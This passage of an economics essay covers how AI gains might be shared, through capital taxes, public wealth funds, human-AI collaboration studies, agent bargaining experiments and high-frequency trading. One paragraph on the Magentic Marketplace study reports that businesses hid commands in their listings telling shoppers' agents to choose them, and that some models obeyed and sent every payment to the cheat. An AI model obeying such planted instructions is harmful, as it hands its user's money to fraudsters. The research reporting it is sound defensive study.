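| 0 | 100 | 10 (10%) | 10 (10%) |
| 10 | 200 | 10 (5%) | 20 (10%) |
| 20 | 400 | 10 (2.5%) | 40 (10%) |
| 30 | 800 | 10 (1.25%) | 80 (10%) |

If prices don't change, the toy-maker's fixed payment buys as much after 30 years as it did at the start, but her share has fallen by seven eighths. Growiec and colleagues conclude that, over the long run, the payment has to grow in line with total capital income. While capital's share of output is rising, such a payment grows faster than one tied to output. For example, if capital's share rises from 40 to 80 per cent, a payment set at a quarter of capital income rises from 10 to 20 per cent of output.

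They would finance it with a tax on capital. After full automation, if the government taxes capital income at rate t and divides the revenue equally, each person receives

(1 − t) × own capital income + t × average capital income

A 40 per cent tax shrinks the gap between any two people's incomes by 40 per cent but doesn't change who owns the capital. If ownership stayed as it is today, the poorer half of American households would get about 1 per cent of income in a fully automated economy, so policies can be compared by how far they raise that share. The illustrative calculation below assumes that nobody saves less because of the policy.

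| Policy | Poorer half's share of income |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| The fixed basic income above, after 30 years | 1.6% |
| 40% tax on AI software income, when software earns 5% of all income | 2% |
| 40% tax on all capital income, paid out equally | 21% |
| Equal ownership of 40% of all capital | 21% |

Growiec and colleagues expect software to become abundant and its share of income to fade, so the tax on software raises little. They put token taxes in the same category, helpful at first and eventually irrelevant. They may underestimate token taxes, because the price of a token also covers the chips and electricity used to produce it. A tax on the whole price would fall partly on the hardware they expect to stay scarce. Software also earns little only if suppliers compete, and a company that alone had the best model could keep charging for it.

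Growiec and colleagues also discuss a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, under which governments would cap the production of robots and compute, auction permits to build them and pay the proceeds to citizens. Economically, this resembles a capital tax that funds a basic income, but it is harder to evade because a company has to buy the permit before it builds anything.

### Giving people capital

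Under universal basic capital, everyone holds a stake in productive assets and receives the income from it. People could not sell their stakes or buy other people's, since trading would let ownership concentrate again.

Growiec and colleagues expect shared ownership to give wealthy owners better incentives than a capital tax does, though they call the prediction speculative. A taxed owner still holds all of the capital and can reduce his tax by hiding it, undervaluing it or moving it abroad. He also has a reason to lobby for a basic income that grows more slowly than capital income. If the public already owns its part, he gains less from these tactics. The argument is plausible, but their equations can't test it because they leave out how owners react.

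The government also has to acquire the capital. One proposal that Growiec and colleagues cite would make large firms transfer part of their stock-market value to a public fund, which is itself a tax on wealth. Korinek and Lockwood think an unexpected levy on existing wealth would do less damage than taxing the normal return on capital every year, but they consider it impractical, partly because investors would fear expropriation.

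Growiec and colleagues say that basic capital keeps pace with the economy automatically, whereas a basic income needs a rule to do so. But basic capital keeps pace only if the public also gets part of the new capital. If people spent most of the income from their stake while the rich reinvested theirs, the public's share would shrink, like the slower-growing fortune in the earlier example.

### When transfers become affordable

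In *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, Nayebi (2025) asks how productive AI must become before a government can fund large payments from AI profits. His benchmark is a transfer of 11 per cent of American GDP, about $12,000 a year for each adult. He assumes that machines can do 42 per cent of tasks, that AI creates no new ones, and that 60 per cent of AI's income goes on running costs. The public gets 14.5 per cent of the rest, a share based on the effective federal tax rate on companies.

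The productivity AI needs on the tasks it can do, compared with today's automation, is then proportional to

(transfer ÷ public share)^0.66

Nayebi finds that AI must be 5.6 times as productive at the current public share. Raising the public share to 33 per cent lowers the requirement to 3.2 times. Further increases help less because the exponent is below 1, and even full public ownership would lower the requirement only to about 1.6 times. He concludes that a moderate public share can replace a good deal of technical progress, and that countries don't need to nationalise AI companies.

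But 5.6 can't be the point at which the transfer becomes affordable. If the public gets 14.5 per cent of the 40 per cent left after costs, it gets 5.8 per cent of AI's income. The last column below shows how large that income would have to be to fund the transfer.

| Transfer | Public share | Productivity needed | AI income needed, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% of GDP | 14.5% | 5.6 times today's | 190% |
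| 11% of GDP | 33% | 3.2 times | 83% |
| 5% of GDP | 14.5% | 3.3 times | 86% |
| 5% of GDP | 33% | 1.9 times | 38% |

In Nayebi's equations, AI's income is part of GDP, so it can't reach 190 per cent of GDP. With today's public share and the running costs he assumes, no amount of progress would pay for the large transfer. This strengthens his case for raising the public share, but even at 33 per cent, the large transfer would be affordable only once most income comes from AI. The smaller transfer looks much more realistic. He may be too pessimistic about costs, since part of what AI companies spend is income for chip makers and power companies, which governments can also tax.

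Nayebi also finds that competition reduces the profit available to share with the public. When a few companies dominate a market, they charge more than their costs and make large profits, which the government can tax. If the government opens the market to rivals, prices and profits fall. Suppose a new competitor forces the supplier of the toy-maker's bookkeeping agent to cut its price from $400 a month to $40. The toy-maker saves $360 a month. If the public was getting a third of the supplier's profit, it loses $120 a month. She is better off, but someone who buys no AI and depends on the transfer may lose. Most of the drop in profit comes when a monopoly becomes a market of a few firms. Nayebi stresses that this is a finding about revenue and not a defence of monopoly, which has other drawbacks, such as dependence on a few suppliers.

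### Public funds and the proposals of 2026

Several governments already turn a concentrated source of income into public capital. Norway's oil fund helps pay for public services, and Singapore's government can spend up to half of the expected long-run returns from its reserves. Alaska's oil fund has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016, after oil revenue collapsed, the governor vetoed about half of that year's payment.

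The most concrete proposal for AI is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June 2026. The largest AI companies would pay a one-time tax of 50 per cent in shares, which a public fund would hold. Companies with other lines of business would have to separate them from AI. His office's announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that a 5 per cent annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) explains that the tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue, and that the fund would also receive half of any shares they issued later. That rule would stop companies from diluting the public's stake.

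At $7 trillion, the fund would hold about $20,000 per American, compared with over $300,000 per Norwegian in Norway's fund. The dividend would be about a twelfth of Nayebi's benchmark. If the companies reinvest their profits, the fund might have to sell shares to pay the dividend. Selling 5% of its shares each year would halve its stake in 13 or 14 years. Sanders's office says the companies, not the government, would bear any losses, but the public's shares would also lose value.

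The bill is unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress, according to Roll Call (2026). But the general idea has wider support. In a June survey, about seven in ten Americans said the government should require such a transfer of shares (Fortune, 2026). Axios reported that members of the Trump administration were discussing milder versions.

OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April in *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The fund would invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI does not specify where the money would come from. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has elsewhere suggested taxing companies above a certain value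 at 2.5 per cent. If companies paid this tax in shares every year and the fund kept all the shares, it would own half of each company after about 27 years, whereas Sanders would take half at once.

### Capital flight and countries without AI companies

Owners can avoid a capital tax by investing elsewhere, and Trammell and Patel's calculation suggests that high returns would let them do so within a year. One answer is to tax something that can't move. A company that puts its data centres abroad still wants to sell to domestic customers, so a spending tax would reach it, as would a requirement to contribute to a capital fund in proportion to its domestic sales. Governments could also tax land, which can't move, or electricity, which Growiec and colleagues say is easy to meter, though payments for natural resources are still a small part of world income.

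Companies often move only their profits, on paper, to places where taxes are low. Nayebi lists royalties, cloud contracts and the location of intellectual property as ways AI companies can do this. He wants large AI suppliers to disclose their contracts when they sell to governments or regulated industries, so that tax authorities can see where the money goes.

International agreements would make capital taxes harder to avoid, but most countries would still have few AI companies to tax. Sanders's fund would pay only Americans, although people everywhere wrote the text the models were trained on. *Position* (2026) proposes a token tax that would give countries that import AI some revenue. The tax would be a percentage of each bill for tokens, which cloud companies would report to the government of the country where people use the tokens. At 10 per cent, a country would get 10 cents for every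 dollar its people and firms spend on tokens, while much of that dollar might go abroad.

Growiec and colleagues observe that foreign ownership of capital can make a country look more equal, because the richest owners live elsewhere and the people who remain are all poorer. Their equations give the same result if autonomous AI systems own the capital.

### A government that no longer needs its citizens

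Each of these instruments also depends on the government continuing to pay. A government that depends on taxes from a few AI companies is in the position Drago and Laine call the intelligence curse, and a basic income is easy to cut. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests reserving the revenue by law for particular purposes, as California did with part of its tobacco tax. This is meant to get money to the intended people, but a future legislature could repeal the law.

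Shares in people's own names are probably safer, because seizing them might alarm large owners too. A single public fund gives less protection, because whoever controls it controls the votes that come with the shares. Sanders wants a seven-member commission to use those votes to block harmful company decisions. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. As long as elections work, this would give the public some influence over AI as well as income from it. But a president who got around these checks would control half the votes in the country's largest AI companies and would depend even less on citizens.

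Korinek and Lockwood recommend acquiring public or widely held stakes early, as insurance. The stakes would become valuable if AI replaces most work, just as wage-tax revenue disappears. They would earn little if AI falls short of expectations, but governments could then still tax wages.

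## Experiments in which the AI is better than the person it serves

Public stakes in AI would pay off mainly in a future where machines do most of the work. Until then, the toy-maker's gains depend on how well she does with agents that are already better than she is at part of her job. Researchers have studied people in roughly this position, though nearly always with short tasks and small sums.

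### What a person adds to a better AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. Across 370 comparisons, the pair did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. If results follow a bell curve, an average result from the pair would beat about 41 per cent of the results that the better party gets alone.

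A person working with an AI usually does better than a person working without one, as the blog post *The Human-AI Collaboration Paradox* explains, but the pair rarely beats the better of the two working alone. An AI therefore usually helps the toy-maker do a task better than she did before, but once the AI is better at the task than she is, it would often do better still without her. Some summaries get this wrong, including one on the marketing site Martech Zone, which says the pair did worse than either one alone. That would be a reason to give up AI altogether.

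Results varied widely around this average, depending on the task. According to MIT Sloan, the authors' business school, pairs did well where people were already better than the AI and lost ground where the AI was better. Pairs also tended to fall short at making decisions and showed more promise at creating something, a contrast MIT Sloan (2024) used to announce the study. A likely reason is that a text or a design has many parts, so each side can contribute the parts it does well, while a decision often has one right answer and one side makes the final choice.

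Clark (2024) reports in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* that in one task, spotting fake reviews, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, and accuracy fell when people made the final decision. He concludes that people who are poor at a task are also poor at supervising it.

A made-up example shows how this happens. The AI judges 73 of 100 reviews correctly. The person overrules it on 12, but the AI was right on 8 of those. She corrects 4 of the AI's mistakes, accepts the other 23, and adds 8 of her own, so the pair gets 69 right.

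She is not overruling the AI at random. She rejects 15 per cent of its wrong answers and only 11 per cent of its right ones. But the AI gives far more right answers than wrong ones, so she has many more chances to do harm than good. In a task with two possible answers, the general rule is

accuracy of the pair = a + (1 − a)c − aw

where a is the share of answers the AI gets right, c is the share of its mistakes that the person corrects, and w is the share of its right answers that she wrongly overrules. She improves the result only if c ÷ w is greater than a ÷ (1 − a).

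| AI's accuracy alone | How many times likelier she must be to overrule a wrong answer than a right one, to break even |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 73% | 2.7 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |

Someone who is five times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one is a good checker. She would improve the results of the AI in the second row but worsen those of the AI in the third. To help an AI that is right 99 times in 100, she would need to accept almost all of its answers and reject almost none but the wrong ones. She could do that if the mistakes were glaring or she knew something the AI didn't, but probably not otherwise.

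The formula counts all mistakes equally, so a checker who lowers accuracy can still save money if she catches the expensive mistakes.

The review stopped collecting experiments seven months after the release of ChatGPT, so most of the AI systems in it were older and narrower than today's. Newer systems explain their answers in fluent prose, which could help people catch mistakes or could make wrong answers more convincing. But the break-even condition applies to any kind of AI, and it gets stricter as the AI improves.

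People can avoid this problem by letting the AI decide. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), on bargaining games with several players, distinguishes an adviser, a coach and a delegate. An adviser proposes a move and the person decides, as in the fake-review example. A coach criticises the person's own proposal, so she can still ignore good criticism. A delegate makes the decision for her. She then can't correct the AI's wrong answers or spoil its right ones, so c and w are both zero and the pair is exactly as good as the AI.

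Even someone who never corrects her AI agent has to tell it what she wants. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded with one another to find each person a book they would enjoy. The employees also ranked ten books so Anthropic could check how well the agents understood their tastes. An agent's ranking agreed with its owner's on 61 per cent of pairs. A typical agent therefore put about 27 of the 45 possible pairs in the right order, compared with the 22 or 23 expected from random guessing.

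Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they lacked information about the people they represented. A more capable model would haggle better, but it could only learn that the toy-maker no longer liked crime novels if she told it or it could read her past orders. Telling the AI what she likes is a small role that takes minutes, but it is more durable than checking the AI's work because it doesn't require her to be better than the AI at anything.

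### Who gains most from the same tool

An AI that is better than a beginner may be no better than an expert, so the beginner is likely to gain more from it. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found this among 5,172 customer-support workers, who resolved 15 per cent more issues an hour on average with an AI assistant. Marciniak (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that those with less experience and skill improved most, while the most skilled became slightly faster and in some cases did slightly worse work.

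Marciniak also describes an experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, who gave writing tasks to 453 college-educated professionals. ChatGPT cut the time they took by 40 per cent and raised the quality of their texts by 18 per cent. The people who did worst at first gained the most, which narrowed the gap between good and bad writers.

Nicholas Otis and colleagues found the opposite among small-business owners in Kenya, who could ask an AI assistant for business advice over WhatsApp. On average the assistant made no clear difference to their results, but owners who had been doing well did better with it and those who had been doing badly did worse.

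The tasks probably explain much of the difference. A support worker can send a suggested reply to a customer's question unchanged. The suggestion might be as good as an experienced colleague's, so it helps a beginner a lot and an experienced worker hardly at all. A shopkeeper who asks how to raise her sales gets several plausible ideas, but she still has to choose the ones that suit her shop, pay for them and carry them out.

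Suppose an assistant offers two shopkeepers the same ten ideas, half of them good. A good idea adds $100 a month and a bad one costs $100. Each shopkeeper tries five. The first picks four good ideas and one bad one and gains $300 a month, while the second picks one good idea and four bad ones and loses $300. The average effect is zero, and the two results differ only because the shopkeepers chose different ideas.

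An AI therefore tends to narrow the gap between users when it does the hard part of the job, and can widen it when it leaves the hard part to them. On this reasoning, better AI would mostly help weaker users. It would offer the second shopkeeper fewer bad ideas, or run the promotion for her. But the customer-support and writing studies measured how well people worked, not what they earned. If a beginner with an assistant is nearly as good as a veteran, an employer has less reason to pay the veteran extra, but it doesn't have to pay the beginner more. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors caution that a study of one firm can't show what happens to wages overall.

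In *Agentic Interactions*, Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra found that differences between users persisted even when an agent did the whole job. People wrote instructions for agents that bought and sold on their behalf, and the researchers compared the results with those of people who bargained in person in the same setting. The results were, if anything, more unequal when agents did the bargaining. They also varied systematically with who had written the instructions, even though all the agents ran on the same model.

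The three economists call the relevant skill "machine fluency", meaning the ability to instruct an agent so that it does what its user wants. In their abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025), they suggest that it could be a new source of inequality. They also warn of "specification hazard", which would arise if the toy-maker told her agent to get the highest price for each toy but forgot to mention that she gives regular customers a discount. The agent would follow her instructions and she would lose those customers. A better model might first ask whether any customers get a discount, so machine fluency may matter less as models improve.

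Some people may also gain more than others for reasons unrelated to skill. In experiments by Sinan Aral and Harang Ju, an AI with an "extroverted" personality improved the work of Latin American participants but worsened the work of East Asian participants, according to MIT Sloan. Aral and Ju have since founded a company that matches people with AI personalities, so they have a commercial interest in the effect. If the effect is real, an AI designed around the majority of its users could leave others worse off than they were without it.

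### When a stronger agent bargains against a weaker one

Bargaining is the most direct test of whether the better AI takes the gains, because every dollar off the price moves from the seller to the buyer. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents trade their belongings for one week in December 2025. Each person had $100 to spend and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell, and for how much. The agents then advertised, haggled and made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, without consulting anyone. The employees met afterwards to exchange the goods.

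Anthropic secretly ran three more markets alongside the real one, with the same people and the same goods. In two of the four, everyone's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. This let Anthropic compare what the same object sold for with different agents.

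For the same item, a seller represented by Opus got $2.68 more than one represented by Haiku, and a buyer represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. The average price was $20.05, so the weaker agent cost its user 12 or 13 per cent of that. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. One seller's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and for $38 when Haiku did. Anthropic notes that the price effects may be overstated if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

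These losses are measured against having a better agent rather than having none. Suppose the owner of the bike would have accepted $30 and the buyer would have paid $80. The sale then creates $50 of value at any price in between. At $65 the owner gets $35 of it, and at $38 she gets $8. She gains in both cases, but at $38, the weaker agent's price, most of the value goes to the buyer. Many participants valued the service, and 46 per cent said they would pay for it.

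They barely noticed which agent they had. On a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides, the average rating was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. After seeing the results of both, 17 preferred what Opus had got them and 11 preferred what Haiku had. With so few people, that is hard to tell from chance, though a mild preference for Opus could also have gone undetected. Someone who judges a whole collection of purchases may also care more about getting the right snowboard than about $2. (One agent bought its user the exact snowboard he already owned.)

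If people can't tell that their agent is weak, they have little reason to replace it, and competition between suppliers won't do much to close the gap between weak and strong agents. A shopper who overpays in person can compare prices with a friend. Comparing agents is harder, because it takes many similar deals to tell whether an agent is weak or was just unlucky.

### Whether instructions can make up for a weaker model

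Some participants in Project Deal asked for friendly negotiators and others for tough ones. Tough instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold or on what buyers paid. Tough sellers got about $6 more, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set. In Project Swap, Anthropic re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again mattered more than the instructions.

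This seems to contradict *Agentic Interactions*, in which results depended heavily on who wrote the instructions. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) helps to reconcile the two by treating the person, the instructions and the model's supplier as separate sources of difference. *Agentic Interactions* held the model fixed, so only people and their instructions could make a difference. Anthropic varied the model. It also had Claude interview each participant and turned the answers into instructions, which probably removed much of the advantage of people who are good at writing them. If so, a short interview is an easy remedy for a lack of machine fluency, though it doesn't help someone who can't afford the better model.

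Anthropic sells both models, so a finding that the more expensive one gets better deals is good for its business. But researchers elsewhere had already reported a similar pattern.

### Buyers lose less than sellers

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain over real products, including cars, electronics and homes. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which were among the best at the time. Each model played both buyer and seller against every other model. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew the budget. The agents didn't represent real people, so no one was there to notice a bad deal.

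The researchers used DeepSeek-R1 bargaining against itself as the baseline. They then replaced one side with a weaker model and compared 39 cases in which all the pairings reached a deal.

| Weaker model | As a buyer, it pays | As a seller, it receives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 2% more | 14% less |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | about 2% more | 8% less |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | about 1% more | 7% less |

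The retail price limits how much a weak buyer can lose. When both sides used DeepSeek-R1, the buyer got only about 6 per cent off, so a weaker buyer could lose only that small discount. Weak sellers could lose more, and gave discounts of 11 to 17 per cent. In Project Deal the losses on the two sides were nearly equal, perhaps because second-hand goods have no retail price to limit what the buyer pays.

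Sellers lose a larger share of their profit than these percentages suggest, because the percentages are of revenue. Suppose a toy costs the toy-maker $80 to make and normally sells for $100. If a weak agent sells it for $86, her revenue falls by 14 per cent, but her profit falls by 70 per cent, from $20 to $6. A weak agent might therefore cost her a great deal as a business owner even if it costs her little as a shopper. Large retailers are sellers too, but they can afford the strongest agents.

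Zhu and colleagues also tested six versions of Qwen2.5 with between half a billion and 32 billion parameters. The larger versions tended to get better deals in both roles. This is a drawback of small open-weight models. The toy-maker could run one on her own computer, but it would have to negotiate against a merchant's much larger model in a data centre.

Weak agents also made mistakes unrelated to haggling. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model agreed to spend more than its user's limit in about 12 per cent of cases, compared with less than 3 per cent for the DeepSeek models and the newer OpenAI ones. This happened only when the budget was below the retail price, so it would mainly hurt people who are short of money. Agents with budgets generous enough to cover the asking price tended to accept it, and some told the seller their budget and ended up paying more than the retail price.

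OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, have released better models since, so the exact percentages are out of date. Newer models may go over budget less often. A price gap could persist even if every model improves, because the outcome of a negotiation depends on how good one agent is relative to the other.

### What the price gap is worth over a year

Suppose the toy-maker's agent buys 200 things a year at the average price in Project Deal, spending about $4,000. If a Haiku-level agent pays $2.45 more for each, she would lose $490 a year. With the 2 per cent gap that Zhu and colleagues found for the weakest buyers, she would lose about $80.

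| Purchases a year | Total spending | Yearly loss, at Project Deal's gap | Yearly loss, at a 2% gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $4,010 | $490 | $80 |
| 1,000 | $20,050 | $2,450 | $401 |
| 10,000 | $200,500 | $24,500 | $4,010 |

Even a modest fixed price for better AI favours those who trade most. An agent at $200 a month, Meta's top price for its premium version, costs $2,400 a year. If it closed the whole gap, it would pay for itself after about 980 purchases at the gap found in Project Deal. At a 2 per cent gap, the toy-maker would have to spend $120,000 a year to break even. That makes sense for a retailer but not for her, so she would rationally keep the weaker agent and go on losing a little on every deal.

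The calculation probably overstates her losses. Most shops don't haggle, so a weak agent pays the same posted price there as a strong one. She might also be able to pay for the better model by the token instead of by the month. A short negotiation would then probably cost well under a dollar, and she could use the strong model whenever a price was negotiable. The gap would remain mainly for people who didn't know they had a weak agent, like many participants in Project Deal.

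If everyone upgrades, most of the advantage disappears. These are the price changes that Anthropic's estimates imply, compared with a deal between two Haiku agents:

| Seller's agent | Buyer's agent | Change in price |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | Haiku | None |
| Opus | Haiku | +$2.68 |
| Haiku | Opus | −$2.45 |
| Opus | Opus | +$0.23 |

With Opus on both sides, the price is almost the same as with Haiku on both sides, but both sides have paid for the more expensive model. If either goes back to Haiku alone, it loses about $2.50 a deal. Only the company that supplies the models is sure to gain from this kind of competition. The upgrade still has some value if better agents find trades that weaker ones miss, as the extra deals by Opus users suggest. But Opus agents may have taken some of those deals from Haiku agents.

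### Fast offers and false claims

A weak agent can also cost its user money by choosing the wrong seller. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Microsoft researchers, describes an artificial market in which agents for up to 100 invented customers dealt with agents for 300 invented businesses. A customer might want particular Mexican dishes at a restaurant with live music, and an order that missed any requirement was worth nothing to them. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, two versions of Claude Sonnet and several smaller open-weight models.

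The researchers measured customers' total gains and did not estimate a price gap between strong and weak agents. When each agent received a list of the three best-matching businesses, the best models came close to the highest possible gains. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still with a longer list. The newest model did not always achieve the largest gains. With 100 results instead of three, customers' gains fell by 4 per cent under GPT-4o, 44 per cent under GPT-5 (with minimal reasoning) and 65 per cent under Claude Sonnet 4.

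All the models were biased towards the first offer they received. They took it in 60 to 100 per cent of cases and hardly ever took the third. This bias gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In such a market the toy-maker would lose the order if she insisted on reading each offer before it went out, however good her toys were. This partly supports the argument that people can't compete with faster AI entities. But speed mattered here only because the customers' agents didn't wait to compare offers, and a marketplace could fix that by holding all offers until a deadline.

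The models differed most clearly in how well they resisted fraud. Some businesses put fake awards, invented reviews or false warnings about competitors in their descriptions, and others hid commands there telling customers' agents to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted practically all of this. With GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, the hidden commands often sent every payment to the cheat. A user whose agent falls for such a trick may lose the whole purchase price, which matters far more than $2.45. Avoiding this doesn't require the very best model, only one good enough to recognise the tricks in use, though cheats will presumably invent better ones.

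### From experiments to repeated business

Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use bargaining agents to handle supplier deals at scale, according to MIT Sloan's (2026) announcement of the contest *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025). People from many countries wrote instructions for the contest's agents, which then held more than 180,000 negotiations. The organisers expect the best agents to combine what psychologists have learned about human negotiation with technical strategies that work only on AI. Large buyers can pay specialists to develop and test both, while a small supplier probably relies on its agent's default behaviour.

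If the toy-maker supplied a chain of shops, she would face such an agent every year instead of once. She could learn from a bad contract, switch to a better agent or find another buyer. But the chain's agent would have a record of every concession she and thousands of other suppliers had made, and could use it against her. Trading in Project Deal was over in a week, and the agents in Magentic Marketplace did not learn from earlier deals. None of the bargaining experiments lasted long enough for a losing side to change its agent or go out of business.

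## Markets and games where machines already outpaced people

Stock markets offer a much longer record than those experiments. In the 1990s, people on trading floors and at desks still arranged most trades in shares, bonds and currencies. Computers now arrange nearly all of them, and the fastest firms, known as high-frequency traders, react within millionths of a second. If the argument from speed is right and faster parties always take the gains, ordinary investors should be worse off now than in the 1990s.

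### How a race between trading firms works

Market makers are firms that constantly offer both to buy and to sell a share. They sell for slightly more than they pay, and this gap, called the spread, is what investors pay to trade immediately. Suppose a market maker in London offers to sell units of a fund that tracks American shares, at £10.00 each. The price of futures on the whole American market then jumps in Chicago, and each unit is now worth £10.02.

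Several firms with fast links to Chicago notice at almost the same moment. Each sends an order to buy at the old price, while the market maker sends a message to withdraw its offer. The exchange handles messages one at a time. If a buy order comes first, the firm that sent it pays £10.00 for something worth £10.02, and the market maker loses 2p a unit. That firm had no information the others lacked. Market makers widen their spreads to cover such losses, so investors who never race pay part of the cost.

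Ordinary market records don't show these races, because they leave out the orders that arrived too late. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill (2021) obtained all 2.2 billion messages that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange about its 350 largest companies on 43 days in autumn 2015, including the failed attempts.

Trading firms raced to take the same offer 537 times a day in the average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest London-listed companies. That is about one race a minute. Most often, the winner beat the runner-up by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A person takes about a quarter of a second to react, which is enough time for 25,000 such races. The races in an average share lasted 0.043 seconds a day in total but accounted for 22 per cent of its trading volume. Six firms won 82 per cent of the races, and the same six came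 second in 87 per cent, so few other firms were in contention. Slower firms were mostly on the losing side of these trades, and had posted 58 per cent of the offers that the winners took.

The average race was worth only about £2. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races brought in about £60 million a year in Britain and very roughly $5 billion across the world's stock markets. They cost other investors about half a basis point (0.005 per cent), or 53p on a £10,000 trade. Eliminating the races would cut what investors pay to trade by about 17 per cent, which matters to a pension fund that trades billions. Aquilina and colleagues think households needn't worry about this cost when they plan their savings.

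These data are eleven years old. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of futures trading in Chicago, gives the same kind of race as the most likely reason orders arrive microseconds apart. But the public data don't include the failed orders that could confirm this.

### What ordinary investors gained

In a letter to the American securities regulator, the fund manager Vanguard (2010) estimated that trading costs had fallen by at least half a per cent of the value traded over the previous ten to fifteen years. That saving is about a hundred times what the London races cost. Vanguard does no high-frequency trading itself, so it had no obvious reason to favour the firms that do. It attributed part of the fall to competition among exchanges and to better technology in general.

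How much an investor gains or loses depends on how often her fund trades. The table combines Vanguard's estimate with the London estimate, for someone with $10,000 in a fund.

| Type of fund | Trades a year | Saved through cheaper trading | Cost of the races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index fund that replaces 5% of its shares a year | $1,000 | $5 | 5 cents |
| Managed fund that replaces all of its shares a year | $20,000 | $100 | $1.06 |

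The index-fund holder hardly notices either effect, because her fund buys shares and keeps them. In the managed fund, the saving is worth one percentage point of annual return. Vanguard calculated that in 30 years $10,000 would grow to about $132,000 at 9 per cent and about $100,000 at 8 per cent.

Most of the fall in trading costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, according to research that Aquilina and colleagues cite. Firms were not yet racing over microseconds then, so investors probably owe most of their savings to automation and little to the later speed race.

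Fast market makers do seem useful, though. In April 2012, Canadian regulators began to charge trading firms for each message they sent, which hit market makers that constantly update their offers. The number of trades, offers and cancellations fell by 30 per cent, and spreads widened across the market. The effect on small investors is less clear, because two versions of the same study disagree. Malinova, Park and Riordan reported in the 2012 version, *Do Retail Investors Suffer from High Frequency Traders?*, that small investors paid 9 per cent larger spreads, but in the 2013 version, *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*, they found no change in what small investors paid to trade immediately. In both versions, large institutions paid more. Gus Sauter, then Vanguard's chief investment officer, told ETF Trends (2012) that individuals had gained more from modern markets than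 professional fund managers had, because a small order doesn't move the price.

Investors gained because they were the customers. The people who used to arrange trades for a living presumably did much worse, since computers took over nearly all of their work.

### A rule that slows down the fast

Exchanges can also change the race. The American exchange operator IEX sends incoming orders through a coil of optical fibre that delays them by 350 microseconds. When prices elsewhere are moving, IEX uses that time to update its market makers' offers, according to a ruling by the Eleventh Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court. In the London example, the price would already be £10.02 when a racing order to buy at £10.00 arrived.

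The ruling concerned a plan to use the same delay on a new exchange for options, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. The regulator approved the plan in September 2025, and Citadel Securities, a leading high-frequency trader, sued, arguing that the exchange was solving a problem that didn't exist. The court disagreed in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Loses Challenge to SEC Approval of New Options Exchange* (2026). The judges relied partly on letters from Citadel's smaller rivals, Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities Loses Court Fight Over New IEX Options Venue* (2026) reports. The delay directly benefits market makers, who can afford lawyers and are far faster than any person. Investors benefit only if those market makers then offer better prices.

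Aquilina and colleagues favour a more thorough change, in which an exchange collects the orders that arrive within a short interval and processes them together. Arriving a microsecond earlier would then give no advantage, and firms would have to compete on price. The deadline that would help the toy-maker in Microsoft's artificial market works the same way.

### Betting against bots

Slow traders do much worse in prediction markets, where people buy contracts that pay $1 if something happens, such as a candidate winning an election, and nothing if it doesn't. Shareholders can all gain when companies grow, but the contracts on an event pay out only what traders put in. An investor who copied the index-fund approach by buying every outcome would pay about $1 and get $1 back.

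In *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, Silverman, Popper and Patino analysed two million accounts active on the exchange Polymarket between early 2025 and April 2026. They counted an account as a bot if it averaged at least 50 trades on the days it was active or made at least 1,000 trades in total. Most of the bots lost money, but together the bots gained $131 million, most of which went to 823 accounts. The non-bot accounts together lost the same amount.

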